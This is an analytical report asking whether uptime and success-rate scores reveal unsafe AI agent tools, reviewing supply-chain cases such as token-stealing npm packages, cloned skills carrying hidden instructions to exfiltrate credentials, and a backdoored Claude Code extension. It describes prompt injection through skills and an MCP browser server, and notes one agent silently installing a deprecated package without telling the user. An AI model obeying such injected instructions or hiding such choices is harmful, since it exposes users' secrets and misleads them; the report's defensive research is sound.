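Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and codexui-android is an npm package for operating it remotely through a web page. *Legitimate-Looking Codex Remote UI Secretly Steals Your AI Tokens* describes the package as a polished program in active development, with about 27,000 downloads a week. Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, found that every time the program started, it read the file where Codex stores the user's login tokens and sent a copy to an outside server. One of those tokens doesn't expire, so users remained at risk after uninstalling the package.

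The theft code discarded any error in sending the tokens. If the receiving server had been down, the program would have started as usual and the user would have seen nothing wrong. The code also ran before the rest of the program and didn't need a reply, so a log of the tool's successes and response times would probably have looked the same with or without the theft. The server's name resembled that of a real error-reporting service the package used, so even someone watching the network traffic could have mistaken the theft for routine reporting.

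People who read the source code on GitHub would have missed it too, because the harmful part was only in the package on npm.

Eriksen says that the package was live for about a month without problems and then stole tokens for about another month, but the reported dates span only 47 days. The Hacker News (2026) dates the first version to 10 April 2026, and Hackread's *27,000-Download Codex UI Tool Secretly Stole OpenAI Refresh Tokens* (2026) says that Aikido shared its findings on 27 May. A threat record, HOL's *codexui-android token stealer* (2026), dates the start of the campaign to 27 April, which would mean 17 harmless days followed by 30 days of theft. HOL relies on Eriksen's report, so it may have simply counted back a month from the disclosure.

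If the date is about right, then on the day of the disclosure, a score that uses a rolling 30-day window, as Dominion Observatory's does, would have measured how dependable the malicious versions were. Practically every call in the window would have come from a period when the current version was stealing tokens.

The package's author also published two Android apps, with more than 50,000 and more than 10,000 downloads, that fetch the package from npm when they launch. Some of the package's weekly downloads may have come from these apps, so its download figures are hard to interpret too. HOL has not measured how many installations exposed usable tokens.

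The author had a reputation to lose, including a mobile game with more than five million installs, so on the economic argument users should have been able to rely on them. When Aikido asked for an explanation, the author first claimed to have lost access to the npm account, then replaced that comment with one saying that they were investigating internally and had begun removing the affected code. The author also denied passing any credentials to third parties. If the first reply was true, an intruder had taken over an account with a good record; otherwise, the risk of losing a large business had not deterred the author. When The Hacker News reported on the package, it was still available and had over 29,000 downloads a week.

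### The cloned skills on skills.sh

In August 2026, news broke of an attack campaign on skills.sh, a public skills registry run by the cloud company Vercel. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports the findings of Zenity Labs, the research group that uncovered the campaign. Attackers copied existing skills and published them under nearly identical names. The copies were harmless until they had built up a good number of installs. The attackers then added instructions for the user's agent to collect passwords and access keys and send them out.

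One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs. That figure counts installs, not people, and Zenity could not say how many users had lost anything. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity identified, but anyone who had installed one still had to delete it by hand.

A skill has no server, so it has no uptime to measure. Its success rate was probably normal while it was harmless, since the attackers had started from other people's skills. Its success rate after the change is harder to estimate, because some agents may have blocked the harmful step, as some did in the AgentTrap tests. TechRadar also doesn't report how long the theft lasted, so we can't compare how long the harm went unnoticed with the other cases.

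The attackers seem to have waited for their public install count, which measures popularity, to rise before they did anything harmful. They could have built up a high success rate just as easily, because a copy of a working skill succeeds at the same tasks.

### The tampered Claude Code extension

Anthropic's Claude Code extension puts its coding agent inside a code editor. On 29 October 2026, the marketplace of Cursor, an AI code editor, offered a tampered version of this extension. The tampered version was available for roughly 11 hours, from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*. Cursor's *Security notice* states that Anthropic did not develop this version and that at most 5,000 users were affected.

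OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) compared the package with the genuine one and found that the only difference was 66 lines of code at the start of one file. These lines ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. They were designed to give the attacker lasting remote access to the computer, and they reported details such as the user's name and which kinds of credentials the machine held. The genuine extension code then ran as usual.

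The attack was much less reliable than the tool that carried it. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* explains that remote access depended on a service that usually requires administrator rights to turn on, and that on Macs a faulty check often made the attack skip that step. The attacker could not have logged in to most machines. Users would not have noticed the attempt or its failure, and the extension's success rate would presumably not have changed.

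Even if every call to the extension had failed during those eleven hours, its 30-day average success rate would have changed little, because eleven hours is about 1.5% of 30 days. Assuming steady use and a normal success rate of 98%, the average would have dropped to about 96.5%.

Early reports disagreed about where the tampered version came from. OpenSourceMalware said its sample came from Open VSX, an open registry that many editors use. Help Net Security first reported the same, then added that Ax Sharma, head of research at Manifold Security, disputed it. Hall's *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* (2026), published by Phorion, the security company that detected the backdoor, places the tampered version in Cursor's marketplace. Cursor does too, as does Socket's *Cursor Removes Malicious Claude Code 2.1.313 Extension From Its Marketplace* (2026). Microsoft found no evidence of a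 malicious copy in its own marketplace or on npm, according to Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026). The evidence favours Cursor's marketplace as the source, but whether Open VSX also carried a copy is unsettled.

On the same morning, the extension with the same name and version number could be genuine in one registry and harmful in another, so a score attached to the name without the registry would have applied to both copies.

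Of the malicious cases, this one involves by far the longest good record. Anthropic had been distributing the extension since at least June 2025, 16 months earlier, and had earned that record honestly. The attacker only had to replace the file. Sharma pointed out that checking the publisher would not have helped either, because the listing was the official one. He recommends monitoring behaviour, and argues that a coding extension that plants login keys should be caught within seconds.

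### Fakes that work and fakes that don't

Some malicious tools are harmful from the day they appear. On 27 January 2026, Aikido's detection system flagged ClawdBot Agent, a new extension for Microsoft's VS Code editor. It was named after a popular AI assistant whose makers had never released an official VS Code extension. Eriksen (2026), in *Fake Clawdbot VS Code Extension Installs ScreenConnect RAT*, found a working coding assistant that also installed malware on Windows machines whenever the editor started. Microsoft removed it quickly. A monitor would probably have recorded normal responses from the first call, but the extension was too new to have much of a track record.

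Checking whether a tool works can still catch some attackers. In 2025, the extension Solidity Language imitated a real one for writing blockchain programs. According to SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft*, it had no legitimate function. It installed software that stole passwords and wallet data, and one developer lost $500,000 in cryptocurrency.

This extension is close to the kind of crude fake that a success rate can expose, since anyone who tested whether it did its advertised job would have seen it fail. But the registry displayed downloads, and the fake had 54,000 to the real extension's 61,000. The fake also ranked fourth in the search results while the real one ranked eighth, possibly because the fake had been updated more recently. A simple functional test would have been more useful here than the figures people saw. However, ClawdBot Agent,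 postmark-mcp and codexui-android would all have passed the same test.

### Honest tools with serious flaws

The authors of the next group of tools meant no harm, and ordinary use gave no sign of the flaws.

One example is mcp-remote, a connector for applications that can only connect to MCP servers on the user's computer. It forwards their requests to a remote server and handles the login. People had downloaded it more than 437,000 times when the security company JFrog disclosed a critical vulnerability, CVE-2025-6514, in July 2025. During login, the remote server sends the connector a web address to open. The connector did not adequately check this address, so a malicious server could use it to run commands on the user's computer. The flaw affected versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 and was fixed in version 0.1.16.

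With an honest server, the login worked and the connector passed on requests correctly. A user could have made thousands of such calls without ever testing the faulty step against a hostile reply. The success rate would have measured how well the connector worked with honest servers, but the flaw mattered only when the server was malicious or under an attacker's control.

The genuine Claude Code extension once had a similar weakness. It ran a service on the user's computer that didn't check who was connecting, so a malicious website could connect to it. Datadog Security Labs' *CVE-2025-52882* (2025) reports that this could have let an attacker run commands remotely. Anthropic published an advisory and a corrected version on 23 June 2025, and the extension stores no longer carry the vulnerable versions. The extension's ordinary functions probably worked well both while it had this critical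 flaw and in 2026, when somebody else used it as cover for malicious code.

The archived MCP reference servers are a worse case because, according to a notice on their repository, they will get no more security updates. Anthropic had published them as examples of how to connect agents to services such as GitHub. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* reports that Glow Labs found four high-severity vulnerabilities in them. Glow Labs also read transcripts of real coding sessions and found agents still installing these servers.

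The most serious flaw is in the Puppeteer server, which lets an agent control a web browser. An attacker who gets hostile instructions to the agent, for example in text it reads, can make the server start any program on the machine. The user has approved only web browsing, but the agent's software treats the request as part of that permission. When Glow Labs reported the flaw, the maintainers closed the report as out of scope because they had archived the server in May 2025. If the published code has not changed since then, the flaw had existed for at least 18 months by November 2026. Glow Labs has seen no attack that uses it.

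These servers are widely used. The deprecated packages that Glow Labs counted had more than 17.3 million npm downloads between July 2025 and the time of the research, and five of them ranked among the top 100 MCP packages on npm. In 98% of the sessions in which an agent installed or suggested a deprecated server, the agent seems to have taken the package's name from its model's training data. The researchers looked only at those sessions, so the 98% doesn't measure how often agents choose deprecated servers.

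An abandoned server could even have a higher success rate than a maintained one for a while. Nobody is changing its code, so no bad update can break it, and calls should keep succeeding until the service it connects to changes. The success rate may then fall, which would show users that the server is out of date but would not reveal the four flaws, which were there while the server still worked.

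Other parts of a trust score might be better at flagging unsafe tools. Dominion Observatory's static score includes GitHub activity, and an archived repository has none, so the score might drop for a good reason unrelated to uptime. A check against the CVE catalogue would miss the four flaws because they have no entries there. The clearest warning is npm's deprecation notice, on packages that carry one. But in one session the agent looked up the package, received the deprecation message, installed it anyway and never told the user.

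### The cases side by side

The cases follow three patterns, and a malicious tool can fit more than one. In the first, the tool does harm while performing its normal function. In the second, the harm starts only after a period of harmless operation or under a name with a good record. In the third, a non-malicious tool has a flaw that ordinary use does not trigger.

| Tool | Pattern | Harmless period | Time until public report or removal | Success log (inferred) |
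|---|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | Harm beside normal function, after a very short record | 2 days | 8 days | Normal |
| codexui-android | Harm beside normal function, after a short record | About 17 days | About 30 days | Normal |
| Cloned skills on skills.sh | Harm after a good record | Unknown | Unknown | Normal at first, uncertain later |
| Claude Code extension, tampered | Harm beside normal function, under a long record | At least 16 months, for the genuine extension | 11 hours | Normal |
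| ClawdBot Agent | Harm beside normal function | None | Soon after release | Normal |
| mcp-remote | Untriggered flaw | Not applicable | Present in versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 | Normal |
| Claude Code extension, 2025 flaw | Untriggered flaw | Not applicable | Fixed in June 2025 | Normal |
| Archived Puppeteer server | Untriggered flaw | Not applicable | At least 18 months, and no fix is coming | Normal until the service changes |

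The tools' good records vary too much in length to support a rule such as "wait a month". Waiting a month would have kept users from installing postmark-mcp until after Koi's report, but it would have allowed them to install codexui-android on 10 May, when the theft was probably already under way. The Claude Code extension's age was no guide to its safety, but waiting a day before installing any new version would have protected users.

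None of the discoverers says that a fall in uptime or success rate alerted them, although other attacks have been discovered because a program slowed down or crashed. Koi's system detected a change in what the code did. Phorion and Aikido sell software that looks for malicious behaviour, and Glow Labs read what agents had installed. These companies have a commercial interest in publicising such cases, which is a reason for caution about their estimates of damage. There is less reason to doubt that the harmful code existed, since other organisations confirmed it in the two best-documented cases, postmark-mcp and the Claude Code extension.

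These cases refute the claim that a dependable tool must be safe. They don't show what share of dependable tools are unsafe, because they include only the ones somebody caught. Suppose a registry has 10,000 dependable tools and researchers have found six of them to be unsafe. The true share is 0.06% if the researchers caught every unsafe tool, but 6% if they caught only one in a hundred.

The published cases cannot show whether dependable tools are safer than undependable ones. Researchers and journalists give more attention to a tool with 27,000 downloads a week than to one that barely runs, so dependable tools are probably overrepresented in these cases. An unreliable tool with the same flaw may never be reported. A fair comparison needs a sample of tools that researchers picked before they knew which ones were unsafe.

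## Are unreliable tools more likely to be vulnerable?

An honest author who takes care to keep a tool running might also take care to keep flaws out of its code. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested large groups of MCP servers, picked without knowing which ones were unsafe. None of the studies discussed here measured a server's uptime or success rate over time and then looked for vulnerabilities in the same server. They measured related things, such as how often servers change, how actively their authors work on them and whether they can still be reached three days later.

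### Why the same carelessness could cause both

The main argument that unreliable tools are more likely to be vulnerable is that careless development causes both problems. A developer who skips tests, ignores error messages and never updates dependencies will probably publish a tool that often breaks, and the same habits leave security holes.

Sometimes the same bug makes a tool both unreliable and vulnerable. In languages such as C, where the programmer manages memory by hand, an input that is too long can overwrite adjacent memory. An accidental input like this usually just crashes the program, but a carefully built one can make it run an attacker's code. This matters less for agent tools. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, found that more than 70% of MCP servers are written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript, which largely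 prevent such errors.

Database queries are a more likely example. Suppose a tool pastes the user's search text straight into a database command, where single quotation marks show where text starts and ends. A search for O'Brien ends the text too early and causes an error, which the log records as a failed call. An attacker can use the same quotation mark to end the text and add their own command, which is known as SQL injection. A developer who investigated why searches for names like O'Brien kept failing would find the vulnerability.

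Many security flaws never cause a failed call. If a tool's author leaves an access key in the published source code, the tool works normally, but anyone can copy the key and use it. A tool that doesn't check the certificate of the server it connects to will connect even when the check would have failed, so this flaw can raise its success rate. The strength and even the direction of the link between unreliability and vulnerability therefore depend on which flaws are common.

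### A census of the MCP registry

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, took a census of the public MCP registry in August 2026, when it held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. Kraishan obtained source code for 14,353 of the servers, about two thirds, and scanned it for 31 suspicious patterns in eight classes. The scanner flagged 2,183 of these servers (15.2%) for at least one weakness and 1,599 (11.1%) for at least one high-severity weakness.

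A pattern can match harmless code, so Kraishan also labelled 414 items by hand. Of these, 294 were scanner findings, 42 from each of the seven classes in which the scanner had found anything. 165 of the findings were real, so the pooled precision, the share of findings that are correct, was 0.56. The other 120 items were files the scanner had not flagged, and 2 of them contained a real problem.

| Weakness | Servers flagged | Precision | Share after correction |
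|---|---|---|---|
| Network access without authentication (high severity) | 9.57% | 0.71 | 6.83% |
| Dependencies with no fixed version | 2.96% | 0.93 | 2.75% |
| Fetching web addresses without checking them | 1.33% | 0.71 | 0.95% |
| Command or code injection (high severity) | 1.06% | 0.17 | 0.18% |
| Overly broad permissions | 0.88% | 0.24 | 0.21% |
| Careless handling of secrets | 0.69% | 0.38 | 0.26% |
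| Passing on a caller's access token (high severity) | 0.68% | 0.79 | 0.54% |
| Hidden instructions in tool descriptions (high severity) | 0% | – | – |

The pooled figure somewhat understates the scanner's accuracy because it weights every class equally, and the most common classes were among those it identified more accurately. When classes are weighted by frequency, about 68% of the findings would be real. After correction, the share of servers with a high-severity weakness falls from 11.1% to roughly 7.6%.

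Even the corrected figures count risky-looking code, not proven vulnerabilities, because Kraishan did not run the servers or test whether an attacker could reach the flaws. One person also did all the labelling.

The most common weakness by far is network access without authentication. Typical causes are a server that listens on every network interface instead of only the local one, or a setting that turns logins off. Neither would make an ordinary call fail. Injection flaws sometimes do, but they were much rarer in the census. If these proportions are right, success rates could fail to reveal most high-severity weaknesses even if they revealed every injection flaw.

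### Servers that change without notice

Kraishan measured silent drift, a change in what a server advertises or where it sends traffic while its identifiers stay the same. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 40.6% had drifted silently at least once. These include 370 servers (4.2%) whose remote address had moved to a different host under the same registry name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

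Kraishan had source code for 6,699 of these servers. Among them, the odds of a high-severity finding were 2.96 times as high for servers with silent drift as for the others (95% confidence interval 2.56 to 3.42). Kraishan attributes this to a common cause, much like the one described above, in which developers with immature working practices both change their servers haphazardly and leave weaknesses in them.

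This is the best available evidence that some form of instability is associated with insecurity, but it concerns drift rather than downtime. Roughly nine in ten of the drifting servers had changed their description, which an author can do every week while the server still answers every call. A server can also be offline half the time without any change to its registry entry. The odds ratio of 2.96 therefore can't be assumed to hold for uptime or success rate.

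Project size could also explain part of the result. In a separate analysis, Kraishan found that the odds of a high-severity finding nearly double each time the number of files grows by a factor of about 2.7. Larger projects may also publish more versions, which gives them more chances to drift. The odds ratio of 2.96 does not adjust for size, so the real effect of drift may be smaller. But if the scanner makes mistakes equally often on drifting and steady servers, the true odds ratio is larger, because those mistakes dilute the association.

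### What a filter on drift would catch

An odds ratio of nearly 3 sounds high enough to be useful for screening. To see what it would achieve, take 1,000 servers of which 11% have a high-severity weakness and 41% have drifted, roughly the proportions in the census. With an odds ratio of 2.96, they divide as follows:

| | Affected | Clean | Total | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting | 71 | 339 | 410 | 17% |
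| Steady | 39 | 551 | 590 | 7% |
| All | 110 | 890 | 1,000 | 11% |

A registry with time to review only some of its servers should start with the drifting ones, where a reviewer would find a weakness in about one server in six instead of one in fifteen. Drift works much less well as a filter, because rejecting every drifting server would remove 339 clean servers to exclude 71 affected ones, and would still let through 39 of the 110 affected servers.

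A server's steadiness is an even weaker reason to trust it. An agent that uses 20 servers picked at random from the whole group has about a 90% chance of using at least one that is affected. Picking only steady servers reduces this to about 75%.

Using the corrected figure of 7.6% doesn't change the result much. About 12% of drifting servers and 4 to 5% of steady ones would then be affected, and the filter would still miss about a third of the affected servers.

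Suppose a filter on uptime also rejected 41% of servers, and we wanted no more than 1% of the remaining ones to have a high-severity weakness. By the same arithmetic, the odds of such a weakness would have to be about 34 times as high among the rejected servers as among the remaining ones.

### Stars, upkeep and age

Users who can't read a tool's code often go by what its public page shows, such as its number of stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to find again. In the census, the correlation between a server's stars and its number of findings was 0.008, which is indistinguishable from zero.

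Risk varies unevenly with popularity. When Kraishan sorted the servers into ten groups by popularity, the share with a high-severity finding was highest in the second-lowest group, at 18.6%, and lowest in the most popular group, at 7.5%. Popular servers also tend to be larger. In a model that holds size and age fixed, more stars are associated with lower risk, and a server with 1,000 stars has about a fifth of the odds of an otherwise identical server with none. But users choose between servers that also differ in size and age.

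Recent maintenance showed no clear effect. Servers whose code had changed in the past 180 days had 1.04 times the odds of a high-severity finding, with a confidence interval of 0.77 to 1.41. This is a fairly weak test because the median server had been updated 16 days earlier, so the sample probably included few neglected servers. Servers whose authors had formally archived them, as happened to the MCP reference servers, had 1.52 times the odds.

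Older projects also had more findings than newer ones, even after controlling for size. Any score that rewards a long record favors older servers, so it may also favor servers with more findings.

Kraishan's model, which combined stars, number of files, age, recent maintenance, archiving and licence, had a pseudo-R² of 0.050. This statistic is 0 when a model does no better than assigning every server the average risk, and approaches 1 when the model predicts almost perfectly. Even together, these factors do little to predict which servers have weaknesses. Uptime and success rate were not in the model and might do better, but there is no evidence yet that they do.

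The server's connection method was much more informative. Of the 308 servers that still declared an outdated method called SSE, 136 (44.2%) had a high-severity finding, compared with 12.3% of servers using its replacement. However, filtering out SSE servers would catch only 136 of the 1,599 affected servers, or 8.5%.

### Healthy projects with vulnerable code

Uptime describes a running service, but researchers have also studied the health of the projects behind these services. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 1,899 open-source MCP servers, analysed the 583 with at least ten stars, and compared them with figures from earlier studies of other open-source software.

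The servers did well, with medians at least as good as the comparison figures on 9 of 14 measures. Their developers made 5.5 code changes a week, compared with 2.5 elsewhere. Automated builds, which assemble and often test the code after a change, succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 70% elsewhere, and developers repaired broken builds in about 14 minutes instead of 46. The build success rate is probably the closest thing in the study to a reliability record, although it describes how the code is developed, not how it performs for users.

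Yet SonarQube, a widely used program for checking source code, found vulnerabilities in 42 of the 583 servers, or 7.2%. Half of those 42 servers exposed passwords or access keys. A second scanner, built for MCP servers, ran successfully on 73 servers from a random sample and found possible tool poisoning, meaning hidden instructions to the model, in 5.5% of them. Hasan and colleagues kept both percentages when they revised the paper in April 2026.

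The 5.5% represents only four servers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 13%. Kraishan's census found no tool poisoning in 14,353 servers, but its patterns could match only undisguised instructions. Differences this large may come more from the scanners than from the servers.

The ten-star requirement helps explain why the projects look so healthy. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025), which covers 8,401 valid projects from six online marketplaces, classifies more than half of projects as low-value or abandoned, and many of those would not have reached ten stars.

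Hasan and colleagues show that a population of servers can be healthy on average and still contain vulnerable ones. They do not report whether the less healthy servers were the vulnerable ones. Their data might allow a partial test, because SonarQube also found ordinary bugs in 84 of the 583 servers. If bugs and vulnerabilities were unrelated, about six servers would have both by chance. Many more than six would support the idea that careless authors produce both, but the paper doesn't report how many servers had both.

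How likely a server is to be vulnerable seems to depend on who maintains it. SonarQube found no vulnerabilities in the 61 official servers, which companies maintain for their own products. If these were vulnerable at the same rate as the rest, about 8%, the chance of finding none would be under 1%.

Active development is a less encouraging sign. Servers that the researchers found by searching GitHub had about twice as many code changes as community servers from Anthropic's list, and 67% more bugs. Their code was also more than twice as long, so size may again explain much of the difference in bugs.

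### Dead links and takeovers

Li and Gao's study allows a rough registry-level comparison of availability and vulnerability. In mid-2025 they collected 67,057 servers from six registries. Four of these only list servers and link to code stored elsewhere, so a link can stop working while the listing stays up. They counted the dead links and scanned for flaws such as injection in the code they could still download.

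| Registry | Dead links | Vulnerable servers found | Vulnerable share of those analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| mcp.so | 6.75% | 377 | 4.4% |
| MCP Market | 3.30% | 148 | 2.4% |
| MCP Store | 0.18% | 151 | 1.2% |
| Pulse MCP | 0.14% | 157 | 4.2% |

The registry with the most dead links also had the highest share of vulnerable servers, but the one with the fewest dead links had nearly as high a share. Four registries are far too few to establish a pattern. Li and Gao also couldn't scan code behind a dead link, so the vulnerable servers all come from listings that still worked. The scan results seem fairly sound, since Li and Gao checked 41 of the flagged servers by hand and confirmed that 37 were vulnerable.

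A dead link can be a security risk. When someone deletes a GitHub account, its name becomes available again after 90 days. Anyone can then register the name and recreate the missing project with malicious code, and the registry's old listing will point to the attacker's version. Of the 1,379 dead links, 212 (15.4%) pointed to account names that an attacker could claim.

Poor availability does signal a security risk here, but checking for dead links would miss most of the listings at risk. Li and Gao found another 304 listings whose links worked only because GitHub was redirecting visitors from an author's old account name to a new one. If an attacker claims the old name, the redirect stops and visitors get the attacker's version. A dead link was about 26 times as likely as a working one to be open to takeover, but working links are so much more common that they made up 59% of the listings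 at risk.

### Servers that vanish within three days

The most direct comparison of availability with danger comes from *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), a live audit from July 2026. Padilla searched the public internet for MCP servers four times, three days apart. The third scan confirmed 464 servers. By the fourth, 193 of them (41.6%) no longer responded as MCP servers.

The servers that Padilla rated critical vanished less often than the others, the opposite of what we would expect if unreliable servers were more dangerous. Of the 41 critical servers, 9 (22%) were gone, compared with 184 of the other 423 (43%). The odds of vanishing were about 0.37 times as high for critical servers (95% confidence interval roughly 0.17 to 0.78). Padilla describes the critical servers as those that let anyone run operating-system commands without logging in, and suggests that they last longer because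 people depend on them for real work, while many of the others are short experiments.

The scanning method may have contributed to this result. Padilla's program confirmed a server only if it answered without requiring a login. If an owner added a login between the two scans, the server would have become safer but been counted as vanished. A server that moved to a new address would also have been counted as vanished. Two scans three days apart are a poor substitute for months of uptime measurements, and 41 critical servers is a small group. The figures give reason to doubt that servers that stay online are safer, but they don't establish that such servers are more dangerous.

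Padilla also ran security tests on 414 servers and found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting to the servers' owners. One was an SQL injection in a document search tool. Searching for a name with an apostrophe, such as O'Brien, might have exposed this kind of flaw. Padilla sees the rapid turnover as a sign that developers publish servers without a security review. That may be true, but Padilla did not check which servers had been reviewed.

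A better study would monitor a large sample of servers for several months and have people who haven't seen the uptime figures audit the code. It would also control for each server's size, age and purpose. If 11% of servers are vulnerable and half count as unreliable, detecting an odds ratio of 1.5 would take about 2,000 servers. Dominion Observatory had runtime measurements for 311 servers in October 2026, which would be enough to detect only a link about as strong as the one Kraishan found for drift.

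### Why a link between groups cannot clear a single tool

Researchers have compared bugs and vulnerabilities more directly in ordinary software. Camilo, Meneely and Nagappan (2015) found that Chromium files with more bugs before release tended to have more vulnerabilities afterwards, but the association was weak. Shin and Williams (2013) found that a model trained to predict ordinary faults in Firefox located vulnerable files about as well as one trained on vulnerabilities, although most of the files either model flagged had no known vulnerability. Gegick and colleagues (2009) ranked the components of a Cisco system by reports of non-security failures. Many of the vulnerable components ranked near the top, along with many false alarms.

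So failures and vulnerabilities probably have some causes in common. However, each of the three studies compares parts of a single large program made within one organisation or project. Agent tools come from thousands of unrelated authors and differ far more in purpose, size and exposure to attack. The studies also count faults that developers or users reported, rather than failed calls. A bug that displays the wrong date, for example, can generate many reports without lowering the success rate.

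The larger problem is how people would use the result. A development team with thousands of files can use a weak association to decide which to review first. If the ranking is wrong about a file, the team loses an hour or gets to the file later. Someone deciding whether to give a tool access to their email is judging a single tool, and a good record may lead them to skip further checks. In the illustration, the steady servers have a lower average risk than the drifting ones, but 39 of the steady ones have a serious weakness, and a user can't identify them by their steadiness.

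A tool also has many parts, and an attacker needs a flaw in only one. Suppose each file in a dependable tool has a 1% chance of containing a vulnerability, independently of the others. A tool with nine files, the median that Hasan and colleagues found, then has about a 9% chance of being vulnerable, and a tool with 100 files has a 63% chance. Most tools also rely on packages by other developers, who may have been much less careful than the tool's developer.

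## Can a change in reliability reveal an attack?

The evidence so far concerns a tool's level of reliability, such as 99.9% uptime over a month. A change, such as a jump in latency from one day to the next, is a different kind of evidence because it compares the tool with its own past. Someone who tampers with a working tool may add code that takes time to run, move the service to other machines or make mistakes, any of which can disturb previously steady figures.

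Averages tend to hide such changes. Suppose the currency tool, which has a mean latency of 126 milliseconds, starts taking half a second longer on the last day of a 30-day window. The mean rises to 626 milliseconds for that day but only to 143 for the whole window. Uptime and success rate stay the same because every call still returns an answer.

People who run behavioural scores argue for monitoring changes in behaviour. Kumar lists anomaly detection among Dominion Observatory's measurements, to check whether a server's behaviour has "suddenly changed in a way that suggests compromise, misconfiguration, or degradation". He would also flag a server that becomes ten times faster, because it may be returning old answers instead of computing new ones. This is reasonable, but misconfiguration and degradation are usually not malicious, and a latency graph can't distinguish them from compromise.

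Attacks on availability are the easiest to detect, because a monitor that probes every five minutes will soon record a denial-of-service attack. Three of the 13 behaviours in the MalTool collection would also affect the tool's own uptime or success rate. However, the monitor detects these attacks only after users have begun to lose the service. *TrustShiftProbe* (2026) tested a defence against MCP servers that behave honestly at first and later act against the user. The defence reduced deception, but when a server stopped doing its job, the defence could detect the failure but not prevent it. The paper argues that any monitor without independent knowledge of the right answers has this limit.

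Attacks on confidentiality and integrity can also affect performance figures, though usually by accident. Two well-documented cases involved ordinary software packages, and the person who discovered one of the attacks had received the package through an agent tool.

### xz Utils

xz Utils is a set of compression programs for Linux. In early 2024, versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained a backdoor aimed at sshd, the program that lets people log in to a Linux machine remotely. The standard sshd doesn't use xz, but several Linux distributions modify it in a way that makes it load xz's library, liblzma. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, made the discovery public on 29 March.

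Freund was running small speed tests and wanted the machine to be as quiet as possible, but he noticed that sshd was using a surprising amount of processor time. He gave this account on the Linux news site LWN (andresfreund, 2024, *A backdoor in xz*), correcting the popular story that he noticed his logins were slow. The processor use was odd because the login attempts sshd was handling failed immediately, with wrong usernames among the causes. He profiled sshd, measuring where it spent its time, and traced much of the work to liblzma, in code that the profiler couldn't match to any named function. He then remembered a strange memory warning from his automated tests of the PostgreSQL database a few weeks earlier, after some package updates. He wrote that the discovery "really required a lot of coincidences."

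Freund found that a login attempt with a non-existent username took 0.299 seconds without the backdoor and 0.807 seconds with it. Both attempts were correctly refused, so neither a log of outcomes nor an uptime percentage would have shown a difference. A monitor that timed logins before and after the update would have recorded a 170% increase in latency, which is a reason to collect such data.

The delay arose because the backdoor searched tables of function names in memory each time sshd started. It had to find a function that sshd uses when checking login keys, so that it could redirect calls to its own code. To hide this, the attacker made the backdoor stay inactive when someone started sshd from an ordinary terminal or under some debugging programs, so the delay disappeared when Freund first ran sshd by hand.

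The backdoor in 5.6.0 caused memory warnings and crashes on some systems, and the attacker included changes in 5.6.1 intended to stop them. Attackers can read bug reports too, so a symptom that could expose an attack may last only until the next release.

### LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use language models from many providers. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. They had obtained the means to publish through a compromise of Trivy, a security scanner. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) contains the transcript of an engineer at the AI company FutureSearch working out, with Claude Code, why his laptop had frozen. The main events, in UTC, were:

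- 10:52: The attackers uploaded version 1.82.8.
- 10:58: The engineer's Cursor editor started an MCP server that depended on LiteLLM, and this downloaded the new version.
- 11:07: The malware tried to install a program that would keep it on the laptop.
- 11:09: With about 11,000 processes running, the engineer forced the laptop to shut down. The file that the malware had created at 11:07 was still empty.
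- 11:40: The investigation found the malicious file.
- 11:58: The engineer emailed PyPI.

FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains the freeze. The package contained a file that ran whenever Python started. That file launched a second Python process to steal passwords and access keys, but the second process ran the file again and launched a third, and so on. This unintended loop exposed the theft and probably kept the malware from establishing itself on the laptop, although the attackers may already have received the engineer's keys.

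The transcript describes a laptop slowed almost to a halt by thousands of processes. Some retellings say that the machine ran out of memory, which is possible, but the out-of-memory error in the transcript came from a code checker at 09:25, almost an hour and a half before the attackers uploaded version 1.82.8.

The cause was still unclear after the crash. Claude Code's first diagnosis was that the suspicious commands were "not malware" and came from a runaway loop of its own. Its second was that an automatic update of Cursor was responsible. But the engineer had photographed the screen before shutting the laptop down, and kept asking. A search of the installed packages for the text in the photograph eventually found the malicious file.

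As with postmark-mcp, an outside monitor had nothing to probe. According to the logs that Claude Code read, the MCP server that brought in version 1.82.8 had failed to start at 09:24, apparently because of a missing file or access key. An alarm based on that failure would have gone off 88 minutes before version 1.82.8 existed.

### Did the bug make the difference?

InfoQ (2026) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy thought the malware would have gone unnoticed for much longer and done much more damage without the bug. Version 1.82.7 offers some support for this. According to Trend Micro, the attackers uploaded it at 10:39, with malicious code that ran only when someone started LiteLLM's proxy server. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, which would be 11:58, the time of the engineer's email about 1.82.8. So 1.82.7 was apparently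 available for 79 minutes without a report. But it was the newest version for only 13 minutes, and far fewer people may have run it.

A better comparison is telnyx, another popular Python package targeted in the same series of attacks. PyPI mentions no crash for telnyx, yet the first report took 1 hour and 45 minutes, only 26 minutes longer than for LiteLLM. The attack on telnyx seems to have come second, so researchers may already have been alert. Still, the bug may have sped up detection less than Karpathy supposed, because security researchers regularly scan new packages on PyPI.

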